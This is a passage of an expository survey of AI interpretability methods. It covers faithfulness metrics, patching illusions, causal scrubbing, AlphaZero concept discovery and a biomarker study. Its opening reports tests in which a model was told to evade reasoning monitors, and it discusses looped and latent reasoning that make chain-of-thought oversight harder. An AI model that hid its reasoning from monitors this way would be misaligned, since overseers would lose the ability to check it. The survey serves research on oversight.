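This source of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The finding rests mostly on tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and in OpenAI's other tests the new model broke safety restrictions less often. Still, the finding fits the concern that training can make a model's chain of thought less readable. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways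 to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

### Reasoning in activations

The argument from working memory assumes that only text can return to the first layer, but designers can change this. In a *looped* transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes each token. If 12 of the 48 layers ran five times each, one pass would have a depth of 36 + 60 = 96 layers, and the model could complete twice as many dependent steps between written tokens.

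Kahn reports that OpenAI used this design for part of GPT-6 Astra. The design is attractive because studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. He thinks monitoring could become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline in Astra to the loops. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about this model than about competitors who might copy the technique and take it further.

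Other designs let the model reason without writing out the steps. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It may do this several times before it writes an answer. Nobody can read these intermediate steps directly, so researchers would have to use tools such as the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words.

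Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tried to decode such lists in models with up to 8 billion weights by comparing them with the activations of an equivalent model that wrote out its steps. A linear map could translate one into a close match for the other, so the lists contain information about the steps. Chang and colleagues conclude that the lists are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning, and that the early lists are critical to the answer.

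Their own interventions support much less than this. Removing all the lists changed only 10.7% of the answers, and keeping just the first changed 8.7%. Replacing the lists with those from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing *written* reasoning with reasoning from another problem changed 95%. Deliberately pushing the lists towards the right answer changed up to 24.1% of answers, which shows that the lists can influence the output but not that the model normally depends on them. These models seem to have reached most of their answers without the hidden steps, even though the steps translate well into sentences.

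## How is an explanation tested, and can a wrong one pass?

An explanation of a learned procedure implies things about the network that researchers can check. The main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

1. Predict a part's activations from its label.
2. Ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, and check that the answers survive.
3. Patch in a value from another run, and check that the output changes as the explanation implies.
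4. Replace every activation that, according to the explanation, could be different without affecting the answer, and check that the answer stays the same. Researchers call this causal scrubbing.

A wrong or misleading explanation can pass any of them.

### Labels that also fit an untrained network

If a method finds equally convincing features in an untrained network, convincing features aren't evidence of a learned procedure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way. These are small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, from the same models before training, and from copies in which they had replaced the trained weights with random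 numbers of the same average and spread.

Another language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether marked words in passages of text activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, even when the word was repeated, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why the random networks did so well. They still receive the same numbers every time the word "cat" appears and put them through the same arithmetic, so the word tends to leave a recognisable pattern in the activations. An autoencoder can find this pattern, and the label "the word cat" will be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that training produced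 the feature.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models, which the average label score did not show. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis on a randomised copy of the network and measure how abstract the features are.

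### Ablating everything outside the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers keep it, ablate the rest of the trained network and measure how much of the network's ability to do the task remains. A random copy of the network is less useful for this because it can't do the task at all.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. The usual measure is

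faithfulness = 100% × *D*(circuit) / *D*(whole model),

where *D* is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. If the whole model gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 11.5, *D* is 3.5. If the circuit alone gives them 13 and 10, *D* is 3 and the faithfulness is 86%.

A circuit's faithfulness score can fall below 0% or above 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 348% for one circuit and 7% for another. A circuit scores above 100% when the parts left out of it normally suppress the answer, so a very high score is also a sign that the circuit is missing something.

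The result also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose that the model's *D* on one prompt is

3 + ½ × (activation of an outside part − 5).

The outside part has an activation of 6 on this prompt, so *D* is 3.5. Its activation averages 5 over similar prompts and is 4 on one comparison prompt.

| Replacement for the outside part | *D* | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Its average, 5 | 3 | 86% |
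| Its value on the comparison prompt, 4 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Zero | 0.5 | 14% |

The circuit is the same in every row. The part outside the circuit supplies a constant 5 that the rest of the model depends on, plus a little information about this prompt. Replacing its activation with zero removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the information.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured such effects on real circuits. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the GPT-2 circuit, using averages over prompts with three different names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

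- Values from single comparison prompts gave lower scores than averages did.
- Ablating at every word, and not only at the positions outside those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.
- Ablating individual connections between parts, and not whole parts, raised them substantially.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates all other connections. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

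The score also depends on whether researchers average *D* before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that *D* falls from 4 to 3 on one prompt and rises from 0.1 to 1 on another. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Because the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many of the individual prompts, Miller and colleagues ask researchers to report the spread and the worst cases too.

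Testing ablations on a network whose circuit people already know may not settle which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. One of them calculates what share of the symbols so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each symbol, which doesn't depend on what the symbols are. Replacing the connection's activation with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the network.

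Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier counted this connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to recover all of that circuit. All three methods replace activations with values from other inputs, or approximate doing so. Miller and colleagues listed the connections that matter under that kind of replacement and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the list perfectly.

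The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. If researchers replace the outputs of everything outside the GPT-2 circuit with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they use averages over similar sentences instead, it needs only the parts that determine which name the model produces. Both methods are valid, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one they used.

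### A direction that normally does nothing

Patching can test a more specific claim, such as that a particular direction in the activations carries the position of a name. Researchers often find the direction with a method called *distributed alignment search*. They train the direction so that copying only the activations' component along it from another run changes the output in the desired way.

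Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the search can find a direction that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, *x*, by way of three internal units:

- *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*
- output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Only *h*₃ contributes to the output. The first unit carries *x* but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

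On the input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and on the input 5, they are (5, 0, 5). A patch copies only one component of the second run into the first, the one along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The runs differ by 4 in *h*₁, so projecting the difference onto this direction adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing *x* with 5 would give the same output, but the patch leaves *h*₃ unchanged and instead uses the information in the disconnected unit *h*₁ to activate the dormant unit *h*₂.

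The same thing happened in GPT-2 on the task with two names. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a block of neurons that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

| What they copied from the other run | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All activations in the block | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
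| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Copying the whole block, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Anyone who saw only the 46.7% would miss this and think they had found where the model stores the position of the name. The disconnected part is also easy to overlook, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in a block like this have no effect on the block's output.

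Makelov and colleagues got a better result with a direction in the model's running list of numbers. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model came to favour the other name. After they took out the disconnected part, patching still removed 127.5%. They therefore don't reject patching along directions, but they want researchers to split a direction into connected and disconnected parts, check whether the connected part still works alone, and look for other evidence about the mechanism.

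Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have disputed whether the GPT-2 result is an illusion. The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of a network's procedure. The dormant path exists in the weights, and the patch uses it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-unit example, rotating the axes used to describe the units can swap which direction is dormant and which is genuine. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. The dormant path also does little to explain how the model answers ordinary prompts, since they don't use it.

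Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a more general explanation of why part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. It proves that if a state is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

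In the three-unit network, for example, patching along the halfway direction raises the output by 4. Patching along the perpendicular direction, which raises *h*₁ while lowering *h*₂, lowers the output by 4, and patching *h*₃ raises it by 4. These changes add up to 4, the effect of copying all three units. The halfway direction appears to carry *x* only because the patch leaves out the direction that cancels its effect.

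Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. If training rewards ever larger changes in the output, it favours directions whose opposing effects lie elsewhere. In one model that judged film reviews, such a direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, making the effect of the swap its target.

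The control they propose is to copy the whole state at the same place, which involves no training, and compare the results. The illusory direction in GPT-2 fails this test, because it scored 46.7% while the whole state scored −8%. Makelov and colleagues' more successful direction also scored higher than its whole state, with 140.7% against 123.6%. Its score therefore probably overstates what the network itself does there, even if the direction carries the position of the name.

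### Replacing everything that should not matter

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, combines these ideas into a test of a complete explanation. The explanation has to state what information each part of the model carries. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input for which that information is the same. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should not change.

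The earlier network adds *x*, *y* and *z*, and one of its neurons supposedly holds *x* + *y*. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the neuron's activation with its value on (0, 3, 9), where *x* + *y* is also 3. If the neuron does hold *x* + *y*, the output should stay at 6. If it really holds *y* + *z*, the replacement is 12, and the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13. For parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, the replacement can come from any input.

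Causal scrubbing is stricter than keeping a circuit and ablating the rest, because it also tests what the parts inside the circuit do. Redwood Research used it to study a network that checks whether brackets balance, and how a small language model continues repeated text. The full version treats every path through the network separately, which is often impractical for a large model because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller and colleagues point out.

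A vague explanation can easily pass the test. "Every part depends on the entire input" explains nothing, but it allows researchers to replace a part's output only with its output on an identical input, so the behaviour can't change. A good result therefore means little unless the explanation allowed the researchers to make many replacements.

A specific but wrong explanation can pass if the test inputs don't distinguish it from the correct one. For the image model that identified fish by anglers' fingers, the explanation "this part detects the fish" passes if every test photograph of the fish shows fingers, because swapping the part's activations between such photographs makes no difference. One photograph of the fish in water could expose the mistake, but researchers are more likely to include one if they already suspect that the model relies on fingers.

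### Several explanations that all pass

Better inputs can't always decide between explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on functions of yes-or-no inputs and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They then checked how many candidates met the field's own criteria. More than one passed in every case:

- Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour.
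- A single circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the same network under causal abstraction, the test in which a simple model has to predict the effects of interventions.
- A single algorithm matched several different places in the network.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. Add two neurons to the staircase network, in which *a* and *b* are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down:

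- first: max(0, *a* + *b*); second: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- third: max(0, *a* − *b*); fourth: max(0, *b* − *a*)
- the light is on if first − 2 × second + third + fourth is above 0.5

The network's total is 2 when exactly one switch is up, and 0 otherwise. If a researcher sets the third and fourth neurons to zero, the total is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so the light still works perfectly. That researcher will report that the network counts the switches that are up and cancels a count of two. Another researcher can set the first and second neurons to zero with the same result, and will report that the network checks for each switch being up alone. Both circuits get every answer right, although they have no neurons in common.

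Two tests can reveal the problem here. Each circuit produces only half the original total, so its faithfulness measured by output size is 50%, even though its accuracy is 100%. Ablating either circuit leaves the light working, so neither is necessary, and the full explanation includes both.

Choosing between two interpretations of the same neurons is harder. In the original staircase network, the first neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2. It could stand for the number of switches that are up, or only for whether any switch is up. If researchers check only whether the light goes on, both interpretations correctly predict the result of every swap. Someone who wanted to reuse the neuron as a counter would need to know which was right, and could find out by measuring the exact total. More detailed measurements therefore help only when the explanations disagree about something measurable. Méloux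 and colleagues also discuss a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation.

### Any algorithm on any network

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more troubling result in 2025: if researchers may use any mapping they like between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for the network's task counts as a causal abstraction of the network. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, the theorem assumes that the network gives the right outputs for the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and loses roughly no information from one layer to the next.

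If the network's activations still contain the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and carry out the algorithm's first step itself. The answer then appears to be a variable of the network, even though the mapping performs most of the algorithm.

Allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations and other linear ones, rules out many contrived cases but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For example, a network might store *x*, *y* and *z* in three neurons and add them. Someone proposes that it first computes T = *x* − 7*y*, and then outputs T + 8*y* + *z*. On (1, 2, 3), T is −13 and the output is −13 + 16 + 3 = 6, which is correct. A further test replaces T with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is −31, and keeps *y* and *z*. The proposed algorithm then gives −31 + 16 + 3 = −12. In the network, this intervention means setting *x* to −17, and the output is also −17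 + 2 + 3 = −12. The absurd algorithm passes every test of this kind, even though the mapping is linear.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People almost always want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, on a task that nobody has fully defined, rather than just explain a fixed list of its answers at one moment. Geiger and colleagues therefore prefer explanations that are compact and predict new behaviour.

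One example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of faces share the same relation, meaning that the faces match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child compares the faces within each pair and then compares the results, the method should still work when arrows replace the faces. There would be no reason to expect this if the child had learned a mapping tailored to the original pictures.

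Testing on new inputs is a good way to check mappings that researchers have fitted to particular inputs. Sutter and colleagues found it very hard to learn the mappings that their theorem guarantees, even when they used elaborate multi-layered ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz recount that Sutter and colleagues also saw linear mappings score higher on the intervention test than the network scored on its own task. Such a mapping may have learned to do the task itself, and trying it on new inputs is a sensible way to find out.

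The answer doesn't deal with T = *x* − 7*y*. That algorithm gives the network's output for every possible input, so it generalises as well as simple addition. The objection to it is that it is needlessly complicated. Geiger and colleagues appeal to compactness, partly because networks, like people, seem biased towards solutions with short descriptions. This is a reasonable expectation about learning, but the intervention tests don't establish it. And in a network that has learned many overlapping rules, the shortest description may be wrong.

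Their answer also leaves open what to do when two compact algorithms give the same answers everywhere, as the clock and pizza methods for modular addition do. Researchers told those two apart by measuring inside the networks. Further training could also separate them, since two networks with identical answers may change in different ways. Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should predict these changes, but testing that takes much more work. If nothing anyone could measure separates two algorithms, their view implies that the network implements both and that there is no further answer to which one it really runs.

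Researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict new behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript, though this doesn't show that explanations based on activations are false.

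### Two accounts of group multiplication

Disputes over uniqueness also arise when skilled researchers analyse small networks completely. One such dispute concerns *groups*, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 shuffles of five cards are an example, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Researchers trained networks to take two shuffles and name the combined one.

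Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks generalise the clock algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle *a* by a table of numbers, ρ(*a*), such that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined shuffle. The network would then score each possible answer *c* by

trace of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹),

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. For the right answer, the three operations cancel out and the trace is as large as it can be. With three cards and tables of two rows and columns, for example, the right answer scores 2 and every other answer scores 0 or −1. For modular addition, the formula becomes the clock's cosine score.

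Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards, and reported a different algorithm. In their account, neurons track whether a shuffle belongs to certain sets, called *cosets*, such as all shuffles that move the first card to second place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place, and the next moves the third card to second place, the combined shuffle is in that set. With five cards, this leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more facts of the same kind leave only one.

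Both teams were able to find evidence for their accounts inside the networks, partly because the two kinds of structure overlap. A neuron that responds only to membership in a coset also produces a pattern that can be written in terms of a few of the tables, so finding traces of the tables in the weights doesn't show that the network multiplies them.

In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues revised both accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure that the earlier analyses had missed and gave a fuller description that draws on both the tables and the sets. They also tested each explanation more strictly, by turning it into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Their explanation gave useful guarantees for many of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles, but they couldn't obtain any from the earlier explanations alone.

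## Can people understand a procedure that outperforms their own?

The researchers who studied networks for modular addition and card shuffles could use mathematics that people already had. Researchers have less existing knowledge to draw on when a system outperforms every expert. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a system might get such an advantage. It may calculate more than a person can, reason in new ways with knowledge that people already have, or have knowledge that people lack.

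A system's advantage is easiest to explain when it comes from calculating more than people can. "It checks millions of continuations and picks the best" briefly and fairly accurately describes an old chess computer, although nobody could play that way. If a system combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, experts can understand each concept and only have to learn when the combination works. If it uses concepts that people lack, any description in existing words will be at least slightly wrong.

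Chess is a good place to look for the difference, because people have recorded and analysed their games for centuries.

### Human concepts in a self-taught player

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, *v*, between −1 (an expected loss) and 1 (an expected win). A search program uses both to explore continuations.

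In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They represented each concept as a rule that turns a position into a number. For example, the "bishop pair" rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for features such as king safety.

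They then trained linear probes to predict these numbers from the activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on other positions. They repeated this at every layer, for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network to tell what training had added. For many concepts, accuracy was low until about step 32,000. In later copies, it rose quickly over roughly the first ten of 20 layers and then levelled off.

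A probe can read a concept that the network never uses, so McGrath and colleagues also tested how well human concepts predict *v*. In the simplest version they used only the differences in piece counts between the two players:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁ × pawns + *w*₂ × knights + *w*₃ × bishops + *w*₄ × rooks + *w*₅ × queens + constant)

The tanh function maps the total to the range from −1 to 1. After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values in beginners' books, where a queen is worth nine pawns. Mobility and king safety became good predictors of *v* later than the value of the pieces did. These results are correlations, since the researchers did not intervene on the network.

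Before he had seen the other results, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, and his judgement agreed with those results. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and he thought this was because it valued the pieces more accurately. He thought the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed differently from that of human players, however. In recorded games before 1800, players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they broadened their choices later. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also sometimes settled on different moves. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply and the other two strongly preferred another.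 Many experts today consider the two replies equally good.

Some human concepts also matched AlphaZero's network less well as it improved. Stockfish's formula for threats matched the activations increasingly closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger. Most of the patterns that an automatic method found in the later layers remain unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) similarly found that they could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers.

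The later layers may therefore contain concepts that people lack. But they may instead mainly compute which move to choose, or represent familiar concepts in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Because probes find only concepts that researchers choose in advance, Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, started from AlphaZero's own choices. They took a sequence of moves that its search preferred and a worse one that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction *c* in the activations that satisfies

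*c* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *c* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse sequence, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Such a direction stands for something that the better sequence has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the directions that qualify, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. Some further condition has to exclude a direction made up entirely of zeros, since that would satisfy the inequality trivially.

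To find knowledge that AlphaZero gained late in training, researchers used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means it would be expected to score about 61% of the points in a match between them.

This produced many candidates, and they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** For each candidate, they collected positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's plan from a worse one. They chose as the student an earlier copy of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
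- **Novelty.** They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then rebuilt the candidate from the same number of directions from either set. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

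The teachability filter is strong evidence that a direction captures something useful, because the student had to choose moves in positions it had not trained on. The novelty filter does not establish that an idea is new to people, because it only compares games, and grandmasters may know an idea that they rarely play, perhaps because they think it is bad. It also describes both sets of games in terms of AlphaZero's activations, which may not reflect how people see a position.

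### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

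| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits a total of 16 puzzles.) Together, the players improved from 25% to 46%.

Every player improved, but the sample was very small. Each player was given different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than reported.

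The AI student also had a control taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no equivalent. They may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the right answer in this study was often a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names Kramnik as one of the four players, so at least one of them already knew AlphaZero's style unusually well.

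### A new concept or a new combination?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it there too, but first put it on a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn. This drew the pawn one square forward, which weakened the defences of Black's king. In AlphaZero's main continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and keeps developing the other pieces. White has the better position after this exchange, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

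Chess books have names for every element of this plan, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen, although queen sacrifices usually aim at an immediate gain. The combination of these familiar elements surprised the grandmasters. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The player called the preparatory move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". This player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

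These examples are better evidence of familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations than of ideas that people lack. But Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because its words already have meanings. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, and their description of the concept is vague. It mentions tactics that exploit weaknesses for long-term aims, and better placement of the pieces. They also calculated how the direction relates to named concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture", but these don't define the concept.

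A player could therefore learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves without being able to describe the concept behind them. People learn many skills this way, and it may be the best anyone can do with a concept that has no name. But a grandmaster's improved judgement doesn't give other researchers an explanation they can test against the network.

### A medical model and a disease

In medicine, an explanation that people can write down is useful because doctors could test it on patients. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to get such an explanation from Pleiades, a 7-billion-weight model made by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and from methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help to control genes. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease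 from loose DNA fragments in the blood. Its training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Probes on the model's last layer could recover both methylation and DNA fragment length. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used the gradients of the classifier's output to estimate which features mattered. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with fragment length.

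This has a plausible biological explanation. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and a fragment from one spool with its connecting piece is typically 167 units long. Shorter fragments may come from cells in which this packaging has broken down.

To test the idea, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier using 11 measurements chosen from 2,478 (seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA). It then tried the classifier on 25 people from another cohort. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

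| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three when each was used alone, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap widely. The combined classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not simply detect any disease of the nervous system.

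The finding about the nine features is reasonable evidence that the classifier relies on fragment length or something closely tied to it, although Goodfire doesn't report removing the features to see whether the diagnosis changed. The simple classifier's success suggests that fragment length carries information about who has Alzheimer's, and would suggest this even if Pleiades worked in some other way.

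Neither result explains the disease. Goodfire says fragment length may reflect the illness or something about how the data were collected. For example, if a clinic had stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, a classifier could pick up the effects of storage. The second cohort makes this kind of error somewhat less likely, since it was recruited separately and differed in age and method of diagnosis. But only laboratory work could show whether and how the disease itself changes fragment length.

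Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, so the analysts were not independent, although the cohort was. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way. On its website, in *Life Sciences*, Goodfire nevertheless calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a large model of this type. For now, the result is better described as a promising hypothesis, which the model helped people choose from a very large number of candidates.

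### Explanations that leave things out

Eleven measurements are far easier to grasp than 7 billion weights, but they can't fully describe what Pleiades does. This limit is arguably unavoidable, because people can keep track of only so many steps and conditions, and a large network's procedure has far more. Any explanation a person can grasp must therefore *idealise*, which means leaving things out or replacing them with something simpler and strictly false.

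The argument does not hold for every procedure, since the three-line program for finding the most frequent symbol leaves out very little that matters. It is more convincing for systems whose skill depends on a large amount of learned detail. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) gives another reason to expect these systems to be hard to understand. Even if researchers learned which property of the world each part of a network tracks, many of those properties would probably be so complicated that they looked arbitrary.

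Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that simplified explanations are only rationalisations. They mainly criticise methods that build a second model to imitate the original. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to a system's behaviour on a limited range of cases, and uses it to estimate which properties of the input mattered most. The formula works differently from the system and sometimes gives different answers, so critics say it can't explain what the system did.

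Fleisher replies that science has many models that misrepresent their subject and still give understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it helps people see why the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises when the gas is heated. In his view, an explanation of an AI system doesn't have to use the same algorithm as the system or match it perfectly.

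This is a good answer to the claim that simplified explanations *never* give understanding. It is less helpful when the system outperforms people, because the part left out may be what makes the system better. For example, the formula with the piece values captures much of how AlphaZero evaluates ordinary positions. But someone who relied on it would never give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, so it fails in the position where AlphaZero's evaluation was better than the grandmaster's.

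An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose AlphaZero and a grandmaster choose the same move in 90 positions out of 100. A description of the grandmaster's play would then predict AlphaZero's move 90% of the time without explaining why AlphaZero is stronger. To explain the advantage, researchers need to test explanations on the other ten positions. AlphaZero's strength could also come partly from its search, which the piece values don't describe.

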